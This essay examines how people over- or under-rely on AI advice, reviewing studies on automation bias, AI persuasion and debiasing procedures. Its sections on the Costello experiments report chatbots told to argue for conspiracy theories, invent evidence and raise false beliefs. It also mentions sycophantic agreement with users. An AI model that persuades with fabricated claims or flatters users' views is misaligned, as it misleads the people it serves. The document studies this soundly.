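The experts who overrated a language model's research ideas were at least trying to judge them. People also accept AI output without judging it much, and a skilled persuader can win over people who do judge it.

### Automation bias

Before chatbots existed, researchers knew about automation bias from aviation and jobs in which people monitor machines. Bengio and colleagues describe two kinds of mistake in these settings: overlooking a problem because the system hasn't flagged it, and acting on the system's advice when it is wrong.

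Some people hardly check an AI system's answer because accepting it takes less effort than testing it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) write in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked over-reliance to complacency, in which people check an automated aid less as they trust it more. Other people look at the output but miss the signs of an error. Others notice that something doesn't fit but assume that the system is more likely to be right than they are.

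In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves, and they scored each person on seven, four of which were wrong. Half of the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure. This extra work made them reject fewer figures and miss more errors.

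Bengio and colleagues cite this result as evidence of automation bias. But the extra work also made participants less likely to reject correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for those with less work).

Participants in the experiment spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so errors did not seem to make them pause. Those who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did, though fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no difference to later answers, so first impressions mattered less than the researchers expected.

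Motivation probably matters too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that people accept fewer wrong recommendations when they are accountable for accuracy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake. That comparison can't separate motivation from knowledge, since experts have more of both. In Beck's experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but it was only 75 pence.

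Relying on a system may also make people worse at catching its errors later. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people still admit that they don't know an answer when an AI system offers them one. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could consult a language model. The researchers chose details that few texts mention, so the model's answers were nearly always wrong.

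People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. People with access to the model declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
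| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice on request, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| The same, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, no payment (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| The same, with payment and a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| The same, with payment and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

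Payment made people with AI more accurate, and where they had to request advice, they requested it less often. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Based on the percentages in the fourth row, the average loss over six questions works out to about 3 cents for people without AI and about 36 cents for people with it.

The participants didn't know the tool was unreliable, so delegating to it may have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it wasn't. Under the payment rule, answering paid off on average for anyone more than 50% sure, and a person who had found chatbots reliable could reasonably have been surer than that. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered every question but the hardest correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right, but doing so would then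 often help them.

The model's answers must have replaced many correct answers as well as honest admissions of ignorance, because without payment people got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% right with AI. People with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average without payment was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. People who are only 30% sure of a memory may have good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer, but once they are 76% sure of that answer, they have much less reason to check it.

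### Why explanations can raise acceptance of any answer

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found this in 2021 on three tasks in which people and the system were about equally accurate. In Schemmer's hotel-review experiment, highlighted words also made people switch more often to both right and wrong advice, though the increase was larger for right advice.

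An explanation helps people judge an answer only if wrong answers get visibly worse explanations. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with a convincing explanation then has an 81% chance of being right, compared with 80% for answers overall. If only 20% of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, that chance would be 95%.

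The first case is a real danger because language models can write fluently in support of almost any answer. Without feedback, participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues couldn't tell an accurate chatbot from a misleading one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people can even prefer misleading arguments. Participants talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot's arguments 4.1 out of 5 if it had defended the theory and 3.8 if it had attacked it, and they considered both chatbots about equally unbiased.

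The participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so some may have judged the arguments by their conclusions. The chatbot that defended the theory also told them more that was new to them, which could have made its case seem stronger.

### AI systems against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found no general AI advantage in persuasion. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI systems were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied a lot between studies, so an average near zero doesn't mean that AI and humans were equally persuasive everywhere. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of the comparisons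 used a single written message instead of a conversation.

Newer systems did much better in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and rated it again. The persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved people, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

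| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI systems' lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching had debaters practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

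A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

Automation bias can't easily explain these results, because the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of claims, more so than with the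 number of accurate claims.

People barely noticed when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that the other party had lied or made things up. An automated system judged the claims' accuracy. Its mistakes would weaken any correlation, but probably not enough to hide a strong one.

These were text conversations between strangers, and the researchers paid people to take part. Professionals may do better in person or with people who know them. In a follow-up, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

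### What being persuaded is worth

Suppose a persuader wins people over just as often when its side is wrong as when its side is right. Someone it persuades learns that it is skilled but learns nothing about which side is right.

Costello and colleagues randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against each participant's conspiracy theory and measured belief in the theory on a scale from 0 to 100. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, several models increased belief when they argued for the theory and reduced it when they argued against it.

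| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only truthful arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every row except the last. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to support the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told the model to argue for them. Being persuaded by such a model is better evidence that a claim is true, because the model is less able or less willing to argue for false claims. But a user usually can't see what instructions a chatbot has received.

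Checking an AI system's claims one by one may not be enough to avoid being misled. In the first three experiments, chatbots that argued for a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations where their claims were most accurate. They could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

The size of a person's change in belief did give some indication of whether it was towards the truth. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If the chatbot is equally likely to argue either side and the theories are false, about 70% of such large changes are towards the truth. Part of this difference may be because average belief started at 55, which left slightly more room to fall than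 to rise. Most participants moved less than 40 points, and the size of their change is little help in judging its direction.

The reason a chatbot takes a side also matters. In this experiment, the side was assigned at random. Elsewhere, a chatbot may defend a view because it has assessed the evidence, and then its view deserves as much weight as its record on similar questions supports. It may also defend a view because an operator told it to, or because the user already seemed to hold it, which is sycophancy. In all of these cases, how convinced the user feels is not a good measure of how likely the view is to be true.

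The false beliefs could be corrected. In the first experiment, a second conversation that exposed the chatbot's false claims reduced belief by 19 points, to below its starting level.

### When open-mindedness makes things worse

People who reject too much good advice need to become more willing to change their minds, but greater willingness harms people who already accept too much and makes everyone easier to mislead. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Frequent AI users shifted less in both directions.

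In the 100-question example from the start, the person gets 70 right, the system gets 85 right, and both are right on 60. The table adds a case with a worse system, where the person gets 85 right and the system gets 70.

| How the person responds when the system disagrees | Right answers with the better system | Right answers with the worse system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches 30% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong | 74.5 | 80.5 |
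| Switches 60% of the time, whether the advice is right or wrong | 79 | 76 |
| Switches to 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 82 | 83.5 |

General open-mindedness, like general self-doubt, helps with the better system and hurts with the worse one. Someone who responds differently to good and bad advice does better with both systems. A defender of open-mindedness can therefore reply that this discrimination was always the aim, and that accepting whatever one hears is not open-mindedness. The reply is right as far as it goes, but it helps only if people can learn to tell the two kinds of advice apart. (Even the person in the last row would do better by copying the better system every time.)

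Some apparent evidence that people can recognise bad advice is really evidence of general distrust. In Beck's experiment, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate even though they rejected more correct figures, because four of the seven figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct figures, while a more trusting person catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 74% of figures correctly and the trusting person 73%. If one in ten is wrong, the sceptic judges 79% correctly and the trusting person 87%. The effect of payment in the film experiments is similarly ambiguous. The advice was almost always wrong, so anyone who followed it less would have improved, whether or not they could recognise bad advice.

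Better evidence comes from studies in which people learned the right answers afterwards. Feedback helped Jones's participants tell accurate chatbots from misleading ones, and Gor's quiz teams got better at choosing between their AI teammates.

People may also judge more carefully before they speak in public. In the last experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the chatbot argued against it, but rose by only 4 to 9 points when Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, even though belief in the theory rose a great deal. Participants may have doubted the chatbot's case more than they showed in their belief ratings, or they may have feared looking foolish.

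People can most easily tell correct answers from wrong ones when the evidence is in view and simple to compare. Participants in Beck's experiment caught 82% of errors in the digits of a figure and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, since they could find the right value in the table. When spotting an error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were shown at the bottom of every screen. People who don't understand the rules can catch more of these errors by rejecting more figures, but they will also reject more correct ones.

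## Procedures that reduce one's own bias

A procedure against bias should help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them stricter or more trusting. Few trials have measured how a procedure changes people's response to both kinds of advice.

### Answering first

Before looking at the AI system's answer, the person writes down their own answer, their confidence in it and their main reason. This guards against anchoring, in which seeing a number or opinion pulls people's judgement towards it, as happened when the listed prices swayed the estate agents.

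Answering first also keeps agreement informative. In the 70/90 example, a person whose answer matched the system's could be 95% sure, because the two had reached the same answer separately. Someone who reads the system's answer first and then agrees with it has little reason to be more than 90% sure.

The danger of writing down an answer first is that people then defend it, especially if colleagues have seen it. Researchers know little about how often this happens. Everyone in the experiments on the weight of advice answered before seeing the advice, and so did people in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, because researchers need the first answer to measure reliance. The under-reliance they found was therefore mostly among people who had already committed to an answer, and without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of it the commitment caused.

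People can limit the effect of their own bias by writing down, before they see the system's answer, how far they will move toward it if it disagrees with theirs. Someone who thinks the system is about as accurate as they are would plan to move halfway. The plan commits them to updating as well as to an answer. This procedure follows from Christensen's independence principle, but it needs its own trial.

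### Forced pauses and forced questions

Designers can build such steps into an interface to make users stop and think before accepting an answer. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions and borrowed the idea from checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to get the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. (The middle column follows from the other two.)

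| | All meals | Meals where the AI was right | Meals where the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
| Forced to answer, wait or click | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

When the system was wrong, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% and raised correct choices by 19 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations. They lowered correct choices by perhaps 5 points when it was right, a difference small enough to be chance. The designs therefore helped people distinguish the system's right answers from its wrong ones, but overall accuracy hardly changed because the system was right 75% of the time. If these effects held for other systems, forcing would raise accuracy with a system that is right less than about 79% of the time and lower it with a better one. Everyone would have scored higher by always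 copying the system.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than waiting half a minute. It also doesn't fully protect people from the system's errors. For meals that the system got wrong, people without AI found the right ingredient half the time, while people using the forcing designs found it about a quarter of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their figures only partly support this. When the system was wrong, correct choices of ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the rest, nearly the same gain. The first group improved clearly more only on the complete answer, which included the best replacement (from 2% to 11%, against 3% to 6%).

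The study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people start clicking through the pauses after a month. They may well want to, because the designs that helped participants most when the system was wrong were the ones they liked and trusted least.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried questions instead of delays. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five workplace writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

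People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts and rejected the fewest good ones. But their over-reliance was clearly lower only than the what-if group's, and none of the three groups differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. Doing both exercises was no better than looking for assumptions alone. Participants nevertheless considered the what-if questions more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a procedure by how useful it feels.

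After adjusting for differences between participants, Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of an accurate judgement, whereas their raw figures show an improvement. The adjusted results also show that people were more accurate on flawed drafts than on sound ones, again the reverse of the raw figures. The analysis may have counted inaccurate answers as accurate ones, in which case the questions helped. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the experiment is only weak evidence that the questions help.

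Giving people more information seems to help less than forcing designs or second opinions. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, those two approaches tended to improve reliance, while showing the system's uncertainty or explaining its answer through examples or highlighted features made no difference.

### Considering the opposite

A person can also ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies on whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Telling participants to be unbiased did little good, but having them ask themselves this question worked much better. People who believe they are already unbiased can answer a specific question, but they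 can't do much with an instruction to be unbiased.

One can check for bias in judging an AI system's argument by asking whether one would accept the same argument if it led to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a teacher who believes in homework asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot cites a survey of 40 schools in which homework made no difference. She objects that 40 schools are too few. If she would have quoted a survey of 40 schools that favoured homework, she must either drop the objection or stop relying on favourable surveys of that size.

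A person can become even-handed by checking both sides equally hard or by checking neither, but only the first improves their judgement. In the earlier example, each side had 100 arguments, 30 of them flawed, and the person checked only the unwelcome side and caught 15 errors. Checking the other side just as hard would bring the total to 30 without rejecting any sound arguments, whereas checking neither side would mean accepting all 60 flawed arguments.

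The question can also make a sensible difference in treatment look like bias. For example, a chemist is right to check a claimed perpetual-motion machine more closely than a report that another one has failed. Other people can't see whether someone has answered the question honestly, so it helps to write the answer down and show it to someone who holds the other view.

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes a related exercise for numerical estimates, which Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested in an experiment. People made an estimate, considered how it might be wrong and then made another. Averaging the two improved accuracy about ten times as much as averaging two estimates made without that step. People presumably draw on different knowledge the second time, so the errors partly cancel.

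Before making a decision, people can run a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the decision has turned out badly and explain why. Someone who does this only for the AI system's proposal will mostly find reasons to reject it. They also need to imagine that their own plan has failed.

### Judging before learning the source

Nahar's participants were better at telling sound comments from fallacious ones when they didn't know who had written them. Judging proposals this way routinely requires a second person. A colleague collects the AI system's proposal and one or two from people, rewrites them in the same format and hands them over in random order. The judge scores each proposal and lists its flaws before learning who wrote it. The judge may then change a score because of claims they couldn't check, since the source's record is relevant to those claims, but should not change their verdict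 on the reasoning.

Hiding the source may help mainly by making the judge stricter with human proposals. Nahar's participants rated unlabeled comments much like comments labeled as AI, but they were far stricter with flawed comments that weren't labeled as human than with those that were. A manager comparing a chatbot's plan with a colleague's needs to be that strict with the colleague's plan.

Hiding who wrote each proposal fails if the judge recognises the author, and people nearly always recognise their own work. The judge can also still see each proposal's conclusion and favour the one they agree with. For a study or a forecast, a colleague can withhold the result too and ask the judge to assess only the method. These steps take time, so they suit a decision between several written proposals better than a quick question to a chatbot.

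### Asking the system for the other side

A user can ask an AI system for the strongest case against its answer, and then for the strongest case against the user's own. This counters confirmation bias and sycophancy, both of which leave people with only one side of the evidence.

Hills demonstrated a simple version in July 2025 by asking GPT-4o "Could you be wrong?" after it had answered a question. In one test, he asked about the "too much choice" effect, the finding that people with more options often choose nothing or like their choice less. GPT-4o described the effect and the evidence for it but omitted a large meta-analysis that found an average effect close to zero. It mentioned the controversy only after the follow-up question. In another test, it answered a medical question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that researchers had invented. After the follow-up, it replied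 that the disorder appeared to be fictional. Hills repeated each test more than ten times with similar results.

However, Hills chose questions on which the first answer had a known flaw, so a system that finds fault with everything would have passed his tests too. He also did not test whether users make better decisions after reading the reply. Suppose a system gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and, when challenged, reverses 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It corrects 9 answers and spoils 8.5, which raises its score only to 85.5. If it reversed 20% of its right answers, its score would fall to 77.

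The reply is most useful as a list of things to look up. A user can find out within minutes whether the Glianorex exists or whether a meta-analysis contradicts a famous finding. An objection that sounds convincing but contains nothing to check deserves little weight, since the chatbots in Costello's experiments argued persuasively for whichever side the researchers had assigned them. People who count every objection against the answer will accept less advice, whether it is good or bad.

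The user should ask for the case against each of the two answers in the same words. Someone who asks only for the case against the answer they dislike is using the system to confirm their own view. It also makes sense to present both answers in a new conversation without saying which is the user's, so that the system can't simply agree with the user.

### Debiasing training

The procedures described so far work only when people remember to use them, whereas training is meant to change how people judge even without reminders.

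In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to play an educational computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Both explained three biases and ways to counter them, such as looking for evidence against one's hypothesis. The game also made players commit the biases, gave them feedback on how biased they had been and let them practise. In two experiments, 481 people completed the training, and about four in five of them took another test 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much bias fell from its level in a test before the training.

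| | Game, straight after | Game, weeks later | Video, straight after | Video, weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation bias (8 weeks) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot (8 weeks) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring (12 weeks) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The game players' confirmation bias also decreased on types of problem that the game hadn't taught. In the first experiment, people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases straight afterwards, but the game players committed fewer of them. Practice with feedback apparently reduces bias more than knowing what the biases are called.

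These effects are probably overestimated, because everyone in the experiments received some training and part of the improvement may come from taking a similar test twice. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with students, estimates an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations over a control group, and reports doubts about the quality of all 54 trials. Longer courses may work better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared students who had taken a semester of such training with students in other philosophy classes, and found differences above 0.80 on four of five biases, lasting up to 16 months.

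People might also avoid a bias in a test but still commit it at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested for this among 290 business students in Paris. The students played the game on confirmation bias either before or after a class in which they decided whether a racing team should race. The case was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Two charts, read together, showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the game.

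Of the students who hadn't yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. (The reduction is listed as 29% in some copies of the abstract, but these figures work out to 19%.) Students picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start. But the gap was wider among students who played within three days of the class, before or after it, and these students were less likely to differ.

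Most of the trained students still got the case wrong. The right answer was also the cautious one, so training that only made people more cautious would have produced the same result. The trained students were also less confident in whatever they chose. Sellier and colleagues argue from the students' written reasons that they had become less one-sided in testing their hypothesis. A second case in which the bold choice was right would have shown whether the training reduced bias or only increased caution.

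Professionals seem to benefit as well. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute session on analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Their confirmation bias fell about as much as students' did, although the researchers tested everyone straight afterwards and had no untrained group. Confirmation bias did not fall more among people whose bias blind spot shrank, so admitting to bias does not show that someone has become less biased.

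The tests in these experiments didn't involve an adviser. Someone may learn to look for contrary evidence and still give a better adviser too little weight. Training against anchoring could even make this worse, because a person who has learned to resist the first number they see, which is sensible when the number is arbitrary, may also resist an accurate system's estimate, even though that estimate is evidence.

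### A pricing decision

In a hypothetical example, a manager's company sells bookkeeping software to 1,000 small firms for £50 a month each. Each customer costs £20 a month to serve, so the company makes a monthly profit of £30,000. The manager wants to increase it and plans to ask an AI system for a strategy.

**She answers first.** She plans to cut the price to £45. She expects this to bring in 30% more customers, which would raise profit to £32,500. She writes down that she is 75% sure her plan would earn more than any alternative she is likely to hear.

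**She judges the plans without knowing their source.** An assistant consults the system and gives her its plan and a colleague's in the same format. The colleague's is a small change to her own. The other plan raises the price to £60 and refunds customers for every month they don't use the software. She has never seen a competitor do this, and it looks like giving money away. She lowers her estimate of its chance of beating the price cut, to 15%. When the assistant tells her that the plan came from the AI system, she doesn't change her estimate, because she has no record of the system's advice on pricing.

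**She lists the refund plan's assumptions.** The plan works only if few customers leave at £60 and few months go unused. The company's logs show that customers are inactive in 10% of months. If that continues and nobody leaves, the average customer pays £54 and the company earns £34,000, slightly more than she expects from her own plan. Her confidence in the refund plan rises to 35%.

**She considers the opposite.** She asks herself whether she would have accepted a forecast of 30% more customers if it had supported the refund plan, and decides she would have demanded evidence. So she looks up the company's last price cut, which was also 10%, and finds that it brought in only 8% more customers. At that rate, her plan would earn £27,000, less than the company earns now. Her confidence in the refund plan rises to 70%.

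**She asks the system for the strongest case against each plan.** Its case against the price cut contains nothing she hasn't already found. Its case against the refund plan is that customers could save up two months of invoices, enter them in one month and claim a refund for the other. If the share of unused months rose to 25%, profit would fall to £25,000. She can't tell from the logs how many customers would do this, and lowers her confidence to 55%.

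She has raised her estimate from 25% to 55%. Both figures are her own judgements, and another careful manager might have ended at 45% or 65%. The same steps would also have helped her keep a good plan of her own. If the last price cut had brought in 30% more customers, she would have had little reason to go above 35%.

At 55%, she isn't sure enough to change the price for everyone. She decides against the price cut, keeps existing customers on the current price and offers the refund plan to the next 100 new customers for three months. Before the trial starts, she writes down that she will abandon the plan if more than a sixth of the months go unused, because beyond that point it would earn less per customer than the current price. If she had acted on her first reaction, she would have cut the price, and if customers had responded as they did last time, she would have lost £3,000 a month.

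## Checking a claim that one cannot judge directly

A person can remove every bias and still be unable to judge a claim. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model had solved it. Few people can follow the argument. Everyone else can ask why it might be wrong, or read it without knowing who wrote it, and still not know whether it is right, so they need checks that don't require them to understand the claim.

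### Scoring a track record

The track-record argument for preemption requires a record of how accurate the person and the system have each been, which anyone can keep in a spreadsheet. Each row lists the person's own first answer as a probability, the system's probability and, later, the outcome. The person should decide beforehand what will count as a "yes" and when to judge it.

A common way to score such a log is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and its outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is a manager's log, with invented figures.

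| Question | Her probability | System's probability | Outcome | Her score | System's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will over 5% of customers leave this quarter? | 20% | 40% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Will the supplier deliver by 1 June? | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Will a competitor cut its price by July? | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Will the new help page cut support calls by 10%? | 80% | 50% | No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
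| Average | | | | 0.35 | 0.18 |

She did worse than someone who always says 50%, because she was confident in two wrong answers. But four questions are too few to tell us much. The next table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks with more questions for an adviser that has been right 90% of the time.

| Record | Range for the true rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
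| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

These ranges assume that the questions are separate. Fifty forecasts about the same election are closer to one question than to fifty.

Finding out which of the two is better takes even longer, because only the cases where they disagree provide evidence. If the system is right in 14 of 20 disagreements, its true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 86%, so the two may still be equally good.

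A record also covers only the kinds of questions that went into it, and it misleads if it omits failures. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a complete record of 67 problems on which mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. By contrast, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026 and said each had cost under $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison, 2026).

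A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs someone else to score them. The First Proof challenge did this with ten research problems that their authors had already solved. Even then, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that it is hard to establish whether a proof is correct without expert review.

### Trying a strategy on a small scale

A person can sometimes test a strategy without understanding why it should work. The manager in the pricing example couldn't predict how customers would respond to refunds, so she offered the plan to 100 new customers. The trial is safest if she can undo it. She learns the most if she randomly assigns similar customers to the new plan or the old one over the same period. Otherwise, she could mistake the effect of a busy season for an effect of the plan.

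Suppose 4% of customers normally leave within three months. If 8 of her 100 customers leave, she may blame the refund plan, but 8 or more would leave about 5% of the time even if the plan made no difference. If the plan doubles the rate to 8%, there is a 9% chance that 4 or fewer leave and she notices nothing.

Small trials are worst at revealing rare disasters. A strategy with a 1% chance of a serious loss each month has a 97% chance of completing a three-month trial without one. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so even 300 clean trials can't rule out a rate of 1%. Short trials can also miss slow effects. For example, customers may need more than three months to realize that they can save up their invoices and claim refunds.

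Much advice allows no trial, because the decision is irreversible or the result takes decades. A patient can't have a trial operation.

### Machine-checked proof

A computer can check a mathematical proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, this means readers don't need to trust the model that produced the proof. Their biases don't matter either, because the kernel's output is the same whether or not they like the result.

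On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof.

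OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after releasing 722. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the true share of flawed manuscripts may be much higher, because nobody could have read most of them in that time. However, Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

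A later account, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

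Whether those failures should lower anyone's trust depends on how the model failed, which a success rate of 9% does not show. If the model reported that it had no proof, its failures are weak evidence about the proofs it did offer. If it offered thousands of false proofs that people or programs filtered out, someone who uses the model without that filter should trust it far less.

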